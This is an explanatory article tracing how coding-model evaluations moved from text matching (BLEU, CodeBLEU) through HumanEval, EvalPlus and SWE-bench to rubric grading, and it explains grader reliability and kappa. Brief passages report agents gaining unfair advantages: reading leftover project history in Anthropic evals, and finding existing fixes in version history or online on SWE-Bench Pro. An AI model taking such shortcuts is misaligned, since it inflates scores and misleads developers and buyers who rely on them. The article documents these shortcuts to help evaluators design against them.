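# How evaluations of AI-written code moved from fixed answers to rubric grading

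## What an evaluation of code consists of

An evaluation, or eval, of a coding model is a set of programming tasks and a procedure for scoring the model's outputs. Coding models are large language models, which are programs that generate text, trained on enough source code to write working software. Model developers run evals to decide which version of a model to release, and buyers look at the published results when they choose a product. A benchmark is an eval that many groups run so that they can compare their scores.

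Early evaluations of code compared the text of the model's answer with one written by a person. Later ones ran the code and checked what it did, at first for single functions and then for changes to real software projects. By 2026, some evaluations also graded the quality of the change against a written list of criteria, and another model did part of that grading.

### The parts of an eval

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and described each as a task plus a metric, which together represent a phenomenon that can't be observed directly. In one example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the correct one. For code, it helps to divide an evaluation further into the task, the material the model may use, the form of its output,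 the grader, and the rule that combines the results into one number.

A task consists of a request and a condition for success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes that two experts working independently should agree on whether an answer to a good task passes. The model may be given only the request, or a whole project with its documentation and the means to run programs. Designers also have to check what else the model can read, because in some of Anthropic's internal evals Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history left from earlier attempts.

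The output may be a line of code, a function, or edits to several files. A strict output format can distort the score, because a model that solves the problem but makes a formatting error, such as a misplaced bracket, gets the same mark as one that could not solve it. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required specific formats.

The grader assigns the score. It can be a formula, a set of automatic tests, a person, or a language model, which in this role is called a judge. In the same review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching and 17.1% on judges, though the sample ends in 2024 and only a small part of it concerns code. Automatic checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they fail valid answers that their author did not foresee. A judge can handle open-ended work, but its verdict may change from one run to the next, and somebody has to compare it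 with expert opinion before trusting it.

The combining rule can change the result a great deal. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three attempts, it has a 98% chance of passing when one success is enough (evaluators call this measure pass@k, here with k = 3). If all three attempts must succeed, the chance falls to about 42%.

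### Repositories, patches and agents

Many recent evals take their tasks from working software projects and use the vocabulary of GitHub, a website where many such projects keep their code. A repository, according to GitHub's glossary, is something like a project's folder, containing all the files and their revision history. An issue is a suggested improvement, a task or a question about the repository, and anyone can open one on a public project. A developer who wants to act on an issue prepares a patch, a set of changes to the files, and submits it for review as a pull request. Other developers comment on it, ask for changes, and approve or reject it. Merging an approved patch makes its changes part of the project's main version. GitHub uses "maintainer" loosely for someone who manages a repository, but what matters for evals is a maintainer's authority to accept or refuse a change.

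Most projects also contain unit tests, which are short programs that each run one small part of the software on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. A test of an addition function might give it 2 and 3 and check for 5. Many projects run their tests automatically after every change to check whether it broke something that used to work.

A language model by itself only returns text. To work on a repository, it needs a program that carries out its commands, such as opening a file or running tests, and returns the results so it can continue. This program is the agent harness, and the model and its harness together are an agent. A separate evaluation harness gives the agent tasks, records what it does, runs the graders and adds up the scores.

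A score therefore depends on both the model and everything around it. Nathan Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, cites an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. In one of its environments, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one.

### One request, three designs

Suppose someone opens an issue in a small web shop's repository asking for a function, log_event, that saves each message it receives to the file app.log. The task's author has a reference solution, the human-written answer that counts as correct. It opens the file in Python's append mode, which puts new text after the old, and writes the message. Three different evals grade four patches for this issue.

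| Patch | Expected text | Hidden test | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference function, with a test | accept | accept | 10 of 10 |
| B: a working function that uses Python's logging library, with a test | reject | accept | 10 of 10 |
| C: the reference function in write mode instead of append mode, with a test | reject | accept | 5 of 10 |
| D: the reference function, no test, and new formatting in twelve unrelated files | accept | accept | 6 of 10 |

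The expected-text eval compares the new function with the reference solution character by character. It rejects B, which works just as well but is written differently. Designers can give partial credit for shared text, but then C would score far higher than B. C differs from the reference solution by one letter, "w" instead of "a", and that letter makes the function erase the whole log whenever a new message comes in. Patch D passes because the eval compares only the function.

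The hidden-test eval runs the code instead of checking its wording. After the agent finishes, the evaluation harness runs a test that the agent has not seen. The test calls log_event with the message "payment failed", opens app.log and checks for those words. B now passes, as it should. C also passes, because the test sends only one message and there is no earlier message to erase. A test with two messages would catch the fault, but the test's author would have to think of it. D passes too, and no other test of behaviour would fail it, because the twelve files still run exactly as before.

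Hidden tests can also fail good work. If the issue had not named the file, an agent could reasonably have chosen events.log, and the test would have failed because it checked a different file. Anthropic's engineers describe the same flaw in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where an audit showed that an agent could fail because the tests assumed a file path that the task did not specify.

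The last eval uses a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a grader scores each patch. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, describes a version in which every criterion carries a weight, a judge marks each one pass or fail, and the weighted marks combine into a score. For the logging task the criteria might be these:

- Two messages in succession both appear in the file (5 points).
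- The code follows the project's naming and formatting (1 point).
- The patch changes only files that the request concerns (2 points).
- The patch adds a test for the new function (2 points).

B now gets full marks, and D loses four points for faults the hidden test could not detect. FrontierCode, a benchmark from June 2026, grades code in a similar way. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists the criteria as correctness, test quality, scope, style and the standards of the codebase, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how the benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers write.

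Some criteria in a rubric can be checked without a judge. A test can settle the criterion about two messages, and a list of changed files mostly settles the one about scope. Style needs a judge, and the wording of that criterion matters because two judges can differ over what the project's formatting requires. A rubric also misses any problem its author left out. If the shop's messages contained card numbers, none of the four criteria would penalize a patch for writing them to the log in full. The total score can also mislead. Patch C destroys the log but still gets 5 points, only one fewer than D, which is merely untidy. Some rubrics therefore include blocking criteria, and failing any one of these sets the score to zero.

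### Errors in both directions

A false positive is a bad solution that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good solution that it rejects. The hidden test produced a false positive on C, and the text comparison produced a false negative on B. Counting a grader's errors requires first deciding what the score should mean. For example, accepting patch D is correct if the eval is meant to measure whether code works, but probably a mistake if it is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

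The two errors push the score in opposite directions, and by different amounts for different models. If a grader rejects 10% of good solutions and accepts 8% of bad ones, a weak model that really solves 20% of the tasks scores 24.4%, and a strong model that solves 90% scores 81.8%. The true gap of 70 points shrinks to about 57. A model that solves half the tasks scores 49%, which is too close to the true rate to raise suspicion, even though 9% of the verdicts are wrong.

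Real distortions can be much larger. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks could not be reproduced exactly because they involved randomness. The score rose to 95% after the repairs, but the team had also switched to a less restrictive harness, so faulty grading may not explain the whole difference.

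### Measuring agreement

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects each with a different kind of error. Random error, which changes the result when someone repeats the same procedure, lowers reliability. Systematic error, or bias, is a problem of validity.

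The simplest measure of reliability is how often two graders agree. Suppose that two graders each mark the same 100 criteria:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| First grader fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 10 = 85 criteria, so their raw agreement is 0.85. But both of them pass most of what they read, and two people who handed out that many passes at random would often coincide. The statistician Jacob Cohen devised kappa in 1960 to correct for this. The first grader passes 80% of the criteria and the second 85%. By chance alone they would both pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of them and both fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, which makes a chance agreement of 0.71. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the largest amount that was possible:

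κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more graders.

Whether 0.48 is good enough depends on the convention used. A widely used scale, which the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, rates values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate". McHugh, in a 2012 guide to the statistic for medical researchers, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 criteria. The guide's formula for the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.72, which spans "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

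Kappa also depends heavily on how unevenly the marks are split between pass and fail, which matters for rubrics in which most criteria pass. If the two graders had still agreed on 85 criteria but had each passed about half of the 100, chance agreement would have been about 0.50 and kappa about 0.70. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples in which raw agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. The correction for chance also assumes that graders guess on every item and that their guesses are independent, and neither is true of careful graders. McHugh advises calculating both raw agreement and kappa, which seems right for rubrics too.

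### Agreement on the wrong thing

This calculation does not use the right answer. Cohen remarked, in a passage that McHugh quotes, that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". McHugh nevertheless reads the percentage of agreement as the percentage of correct data, which holds only if two graders never make the same mistake. In the example above, at least 15 marks must be wrong because the graders disagreed on 15 criteria, but both graders could also be wrong on any of the other 85.

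The hidden test for the logging function is an example of this. It would accept patch C every time in a hundred runs, so it is perfectly reliable, but the shop would still lose every message except the last. Judges can also share a fault. Two judges that both give extra credit for long comments may agree closely on a style score that has little to do with what the project's maintainers want.

Evidence of validity has to come from outside the grading, for example from what maintainers do with patches that score well. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any such evidence for their own benchmark. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, research on judges has concentrated on consistency, and early studies that looked further mostly compared the judge's scores with human ratings, which have their own problems. These comparisons can be loose. In SummEval,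 a widely used collection of rated summaries, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later studies used those scores to check judges that had been given other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100.

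## From matching text to running code, 2018 to 2023

In the late 2010s, researchers who built code-generating models usually scored the output by comparing its text with a reference solution. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists thirteen models and papers from 2016 to 2022, ten of which reported BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation. A few groups were already running the code, and one 2018 paper on the list reported how often the output executed correctly. After 2021, running the code became the normal way to grade short programs.

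### Exact match and BLEU

Exact match is the character-by-character comparison from the logging example. The score is the percentage of tasks on which the output is identical to the reference solution.

BLEU, which dates from 2002, gives partial credit for shared wording. The grader splits the output and the reference program into tokens (names, keywords and symbols). It then calculates the fraction of the output's tokens that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens. A repeated token counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these four fractions. If the output is shorter than the reference, the grader multiplies the score by a penalty of e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

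Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True if x lies between low and high. Here are the reference and two model outputs:

```
reference:  return low <= x and x <= high
wrong:      return low <= x and x >= high
correct:    return x >= low and x <= high
```

The wrong program has one comparison sign reversed, so for the range 1 to 10 it rejects 5 and accepts 50. The correct program only writes the first comparison the other way round, which doesn't change the result.

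| Tokens in a run | Wrong program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 match | 7 of 8 match |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.40 |

All three lines have eight tokens, so there is no length penalty. The wrong program scores (7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71, and the correct one scores (7/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.40. The wrong program scores higher because its reversed sign comes near the end and leaves most of the longer runs of matching tokens intact, while the correct program's harmless rearrangement breaks them up. Both programs score zero on exact match.

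Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of these accidents but not all. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compared three systems that fix bugs in Java functions. The weakest had a BLEU score of 90.35 out of 100, but human judges rated its output 1.378 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 3% of its fixes matched the reference exactly. A bug fix usually changes a small part of a function, so a system that copies the faulty code almost unchanged will still match most of the correct text.

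### What CodeBLEU added

CodeBLEU keeps the comparison with a reference but also looks at the structure of the program. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

The second part, BLEU_weight, compares single tokens again, but the language's keywords, such as "return", count five times as much as other tokens.

For Match_ast, a parser turns each program into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how expressions fit inside statements. The grader removes the tree's leaves, which contain the names, and calculates what share of the reference's subtrees also occur in the output. Renaming a variable therefore doesn't lower this score.

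Match_df compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value. The grader graphs these links, replaces the variable names with neutral ones, and calculates the share of the reference's links that also appear in the output.

Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should return y, the mean of an array, but returns x. Its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but its data flow differs because the returned value comes from another variable. CodeBLEU also penalizes harmless changes less than BLEU does. A correct program with one renamed variable had a BLEU score of at most 75.71 and a CodeBLEU score of at least 83.97.

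It still scores the wrong program higher in the range example, though. Without their leaves, both outputs have the same tree as the reference, and both take their values from the same three inputs. Both also score 15/16 on the keyword part. With equal weights, the wrong program gets about 0.91 and the correct one 0.83. With the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend (0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4), the scores are about 0.96 and 0.93. None of the four parts accounts for what a comparison sign does.

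To check CodeBLEU, Ren and colleagues had ten people rate outputs on three kinds of task. CodeBLEU correlated better with the ratings than BLEU did on all three, for example 0.970 against 0.940 for translating Java into C#. On bug fixing, exact match did better than either, at 0.999. But each correlation is based on the average scores of only three or four systems, and with so few points, almost any metric that puts the systems in roughly the right order will correlate highly.

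Evtikhiev and Sokolov tested six metrics, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, against developers' grades of generated code on a scale from 0 to 4. They mixed outputs from different models to create many more systems to compare. On a set of Python one-liners, a difference of less than five points on any of the metrics was too small to show with 95% certainty which of two systems people preferred. ChrF, one of the six, compares only runs of characters, yet it agreed with the developers better than CodeBLEU did.

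Ren and colleagues knew that evaluators could run the code and compare its results instead. They objected that this requires a separate setup for each programming language, with the right compiler and enough computing power. But that isn't much work for a few hundred short functions in one language.

### HumanEval

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python tasks that OpenAI released in 2021 to test Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand because the training data already contained solutions to existing problems (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). They knew of more than ten public repositories with answers to problems from one popular contest site alone.

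Each prompt contains a function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring, a short description inside the code that often includes examples. The model writes the body of the function. The evaluation harness then runs the function against an average of 7.7 tests per task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the computer from harmful programs. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

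One task is to write is_prime, which returns True for prime numbers. The paper prints eight answers from Codex, and three are essentially the same loop, which tries every divisor from 2 upwards and returns True if none divides the number. The loop is correct for every number from 2 upwards, but it returns True for 1. The docstring gives False as the answer for 1, and all three fail the harness's tests.

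Chen and colleagues also used HumanEval to check BLEU. They split the largest Codex model's answers into those that passed the tests and those that failed, then calculated BLEU scores for both groups against the reference solutions. In the four randomly chosen tasks they plotted, the scores overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones. The failing programs certainly behaved differently from the reference, but some of the passing ones may also have been wrong, since passing seven or eight tests doesn't prove a program correct.

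Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt at each. GPT-3, the general language model that OpenAI had released the year before, solved none, and GPT-J, an open model trained partly on code, solved 11.4%. In *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, pakodas reports that the best models now score above 99%, but that they lost between 19 and 47 percentage points when researchers rewrote the tasks. pakodas attributes the drop to memorized solutions, which is probably part of the explanation, but a rewritten task can also be harder than the original.

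Two other collections from 2021 had similar graders. MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has 974 beginners' tasks with three tests each and, unlike HumanEval, includes all the tests in the prompt. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found that many tasks had vague descriptions or odd function signatures. They repaired some of them, and the share solved rose from 63% to 79% on 100 tasks tested before and after the repairs. So running the code did not get rid of false negatives. APPS, introduced in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), is much harder. It has 10,000 problems from programming websites, with an average of 21.2 tests per problem in the test set. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level ones.

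### Estimating pass@k

Codex did far better with more attempts, so Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If evaluators knew the model's true success rate p on a task, they could calculate pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, but in practice they have to estimate it. Generating exactly k answers and checking whether any passes gives only a yes or no for each task, which Lambert compares to a coin flip.

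Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 answers per task and counted the number c that passed. Suppose someone now draws k of the n answers at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Since n − c answers failed, C(n − c, k) of the draws contain nothing but failures. The chance of drawing at least one success is therefore:

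pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this over all tasks.

With n = 10 answers, of which c = 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible draws contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. For k = 8 and above, pass@k is exactly 1 because there are only seven failures.

Putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. With the observed rate of 0.30, the estimate is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. For example, suppose the true success rate is 0.5 and n and k are both 2, so the right answer is 0.75. The model gets zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Using the observed rate gives estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

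This works for any n and k. The probability that all k answers in any particular group fail is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such groups in which every answer did fail, so over many repetitions it averages exactly (1 − p)^k. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. Unbiasedness matters for comparisons because a lab using the tempting method could raise its score just by generating more answers.

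A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer. Chen and colleagues gave a version of Codex extra training on standalone functions, and it solved 37.7% of the tasks with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one answer passed on 77.5% of the tasks. But a programmer without tests needs another way to choose an answer. When the researchers chose the one with the highest average probability per token, it passed on 44.5% of the tasks.

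The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. For one mid-sized Codex model, a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since 100 varied answers are more likely to include a correct one than 100 similar ones.

### More tests for the same tasks

HumanEval's average of 7.7 tests per task can miss mistakes. One task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution passed every test, even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that doesn't keep its contents in order. Liu, Xia and colleagues exposed the error in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) by running the solution on two copies of the list [6, 8, 1].

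Their system, EvalPlus, generates such inputs automatically. It gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs and prompts it for difficult new ones, which yields about 30 per task. Then it makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions that an input must meet, such as being a positive number, so that EvalPlus could discard inputs the function was not meant to handle. Finally, it runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares the results.

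By the count of Liu and colleagues, this raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. They tested 26 models, and nearly all the scores fell. These are some of the results for a single answer per task, with the randomness turned off:

| Model | Original tests | With extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
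| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4's score dropped because 20 of its 164 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The extra tests also moved ChatGPT behind two open models: WizardCoder, which it had tied with, and Phind, which it had beaten. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that weak tests can produce a wrong ranking.

I would be cautious about that particular example.

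ChatGPT trailed WizardCoder by only two tasks. When Liu and colleagues instead sampled many answers per task, ChatGPT stayed ahead of WizardCoder with the extra tests, 62.5% to 54.5%, and Phind led ChatGPT even on the original tests. The evidence that scores fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the new ranking.

The choice of tests also mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues built several small suites of 11 to 16 tests per task. One had just enough tests to cover the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, and GPT-4 scored 86.0% on it. Another, with about 14 tests per task, used tests that had caught errors in other models' programs. GPT-4 scored 78.7% on that suite, close to its result on the full one.

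EvalPlus relies completely on the reference solutions, and 18 of those in HumanEval were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference for a function that checks dates lacked a pair of brackets, so it rejected 31 December. None of the original tests included such a date. Using these references with the new inputs, EvalPlus would have marked correct programs as wrong, so the researchers first rewrote all the reference solutions.

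The extended tests are still used. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which examines how models revise code over several rounds of conversation, takes its starting tasks from HumanEval and MBPP and grades the models' code with EvalPlus.

### What practitioners called an eval in 2023

Outside research, many developers used a simpler format. OpenAI's *Evals* repository dates from January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects. Its introduction describes software for running evaluations and a public collection of them. For a time, OpenAI gave access to GPT-4 to people who contributed good evaluations.

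OpenAI's *build eval*, the instructions for contributors, defines an eval as "a dataset and a choice of eval class", where the class is the program that does the grading. In the basic version, each record has an "input", which is the prompt, and an "ideal", which is the correct answer or a list of acceptable ones. The contributor then chooses one of three matching functions: Match, Includes or FuzzyMatch.

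In a later guide, OpenAI (2024) gives the example of a question about the year Barack Obama was first elected president. The ideal answer is "2008", and the grader accepts any output that contains those characters. Unlike exact match, this allows different phrasings, but it would also accept the wrong answer "2004, not 2008".

For answers that vary too much for matching, the framework already let a second model grade them. The guide's main example is a set of 194 questions about databases, which the model answers with SQL queries. One question is how many car makers there are in Germany, and the ideal answer is a complete query. The grading model judges the answer without anyone running the query, and according to the description, it may reject correct SQL or accept incorrect SQL. So more than two years after HumanEval, OpenAI's example of a coding eval still compared the answer with a reference,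 using a model instead of BLEU.

OpenAI advised contributors to check model graders. They could add a human verdict to each record and run a second eval that measured how often the model's grades matched the human verdicts. Systematic studies of model judges came soon afterwards.

### What running the code left fixed

HumanEval and MBPP accept any function body that works, but whoever writes the task still decides almost everything else. The function has to be self-contained, and a model doesn't have to read other files, find the cause of a fault or avoid breaking something elsewhere. MBPP's contributors had to write code that runs by itself, and half of their reference solutions are no more than five lines long.

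The signature is fixed too, because the tests call the function by name and pass inputs in a fixed order. Choosing which functions a job needs and where they belong is not part of the task. APPS mostly requires whole programs, but these must still read input and print output in a set format.

Each answer is marked only as a pass or a fail, which hides differences between correct programs. To confirm that 13,441 is prime, one correct is_prime function printed by Chen and colleagues tries 13,439 divisors, while another tries 57 after ruling out even numbers. Both count as solved. A time limit could separate them, but testing their output would not show which is easier to read or maintain. SWE-bench, which appeared in late 2023, replaced the single function with a whole repository, but its tests still only pass or fail a patch.

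## Real repositories and hidden tests, 2023 to 2025

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a model a whole software project and an issue reported by its users, then runs hidden tests on the model's changes. Its 2,294 tasks come from the public records of twelve popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Unlike HumanEval's handwritten tasks, each is a problem a developer had already solved.

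### From an issue to a task

A merged pull request can supply most of what an eval needs. The issue it resolves describes the problem, the new code is a reference solution, and developers often add tests in the same pull request. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and searched their titles, descriptions and commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change) for an issue number after a word such as "fixes" or "closes". They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

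A script then split each pull request in two. Changes to files with words like "tests" in their paths became the hidden tests, and the rest became the reference solution. The researchers ran the tests before and after applying the reference solution, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks where the software would not install, and tasks where the tests first failed because they used a name that did not exist yet, which a model would have little chance of guessing. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

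The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the pull request. The issue text averages 195 words, and the repository averages 438,000 lines of code. The model does not get the tests, the reference solution or the discussion in the pull request. It answers with a patch that lists the lines to remove and add.

To grade the patch, the evaluation harness restores the old repository, installs the software, adds the hidden tests and applies the patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the harness tries a simple repair, such as recalculating the line numbers. If the repair fails, the task scores zero. Otherwise the harness runs the tests.

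### The two groups of hidden tests

The two earlier runs, without and with the reference solution, determine how each test counts:

| Without the reference solution | With it | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|
| fail | pass | must pass (FAIL_TO_PASS) |
| pass | pass | must pass (PASS_TO_PASS) |
| fail | fail | ignored |
| pass | fail | ignored |

The FAIL_TO_PASS tests check whether the patch resolves the issue, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests check whether it broke something that used to work. About 60% of tasks have only one FAIL_TO_PASS test, but a few tasks with very many raise the average to 9.1. The median task also has 51 tests that check existing behaviour.

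One task comes from Sphinx, a documentation generator. According to the issue, Sphinx formats a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for this kind of work, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test that runs with the setting off caught the mistake.

A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both groups. A patch that fixes the problem but fails one test out of sixty scores zero, the same as an empty patch.

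The harness can also miss new faults, because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, cites research in which some passing patches caused failures when the researchers ran the project's whole test suite.

### What became open and what stayed closed

In SWE-bench, unlike HumanEval, the model decides which files to edit, whether to add functions, and how long the patch should be. The reference solutions change an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, but a model's patch doesn't have to match them. Claude 2's patches that could be applied to the files averaged 19.6 lines, while the reference patches for the same tasks averaged 44.1.

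Each task still has one set of tests and one yes-or-no result, and the model cannot ask the person who opened the issue what they meant. The tests also don't measure most of what a reviewer would comment on, such as the unrelated formatting changes in patch D of the logging example. Jimenez and colleagues read eleven patches closely and noticed that the models wrote primitive Python, made little use of the project's existing code and did little to match its style. They warned that tests alone were not enough, because generated code is often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code.

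Claude 2 had the best of the first scores, resolving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. The test setup partly explains the low scores. The models of 2023 could not read a whole repository at once, and the researchers did not let them browse it. A keyword search chose the files for each prompt, and in almost half of the tasks it found none of the files that the reference solution changes, even when the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens. When the researchers supplied exactly those files, Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%. Formatting was another obstacle, since fewer than half of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the files.

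Agents removed much of this handicap because they could search the repository and run commands themselves. SWE-agent, from the same research group, scored 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. By August 2024 the best system had reached 20%.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how much its models could do without supervision, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. One is based on a scikit-learn issue in which a user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" argument and asked whether they were missing something. An agent could reasonably make the argument work. But the developers had decided to phase it out, and the hidden test requires a warning with the exact text "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence about its removal in version 0.24. They had settled on the wording in the pull request,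 which the agent cannot see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for such problems. Three developers separately reviewed each task, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task with a 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other major problems.

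Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It then selected 500 of these, including as many as possible that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

A single reviewer could flag a task for unfair tests, so the 61.1% is not an estimate of how many tasks really had them. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one fair task in five, independently of the others, the chance that all three would accept a fair task would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and the procedure would discard almost half of the fair tasks. The reviewers also did not necessarily know the projects well. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

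GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated length, so the new set's smaller share of long tasks doesn't fully explain the increase. That fits OpenAI's explanation that it had removed impossible tasks. But some of the discarded tasks may only have been hard to interpret, and working out what a user wants is part of a developer's job.

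The filtering left mostly small repairs. Brand and Denain report that nearly half the tasks come from Django, and that reviewers estimated about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Tasks estimated at under 15 minutes make up 39% of the benchmark and average five changed lines. These estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four issues from the under-15-minute group, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

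By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in which they counted 161 tasks that require changing only one or two lines. They excluded changes of ten lines or fewer from their own benchmark, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The tasks come from 41 repositories and cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

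They were also concerned about memorised answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public and popular, so a model may have read both the issue and its solution during training. SWE-Bench Pro has three parts:

- A public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, which produces most of the scores that developers publish.
- A held-out set of 858 similar tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale keeps these tasks private so that it can later check whether models have become too closely adapted to the public ones.
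- A commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that Scale obtained from startups. Scale publishes scores for this set but not the code.

The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Anyone can still copy a public repository, however, so the startups' private code is a stronger safeguard. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on those from the startups. Memorisation could explain the difference, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with.

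An agent that hasn't memorized an answer can still look it up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that some agents found existing fixes in the repository's version history or looked online for the corrected code. In its own runs, CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

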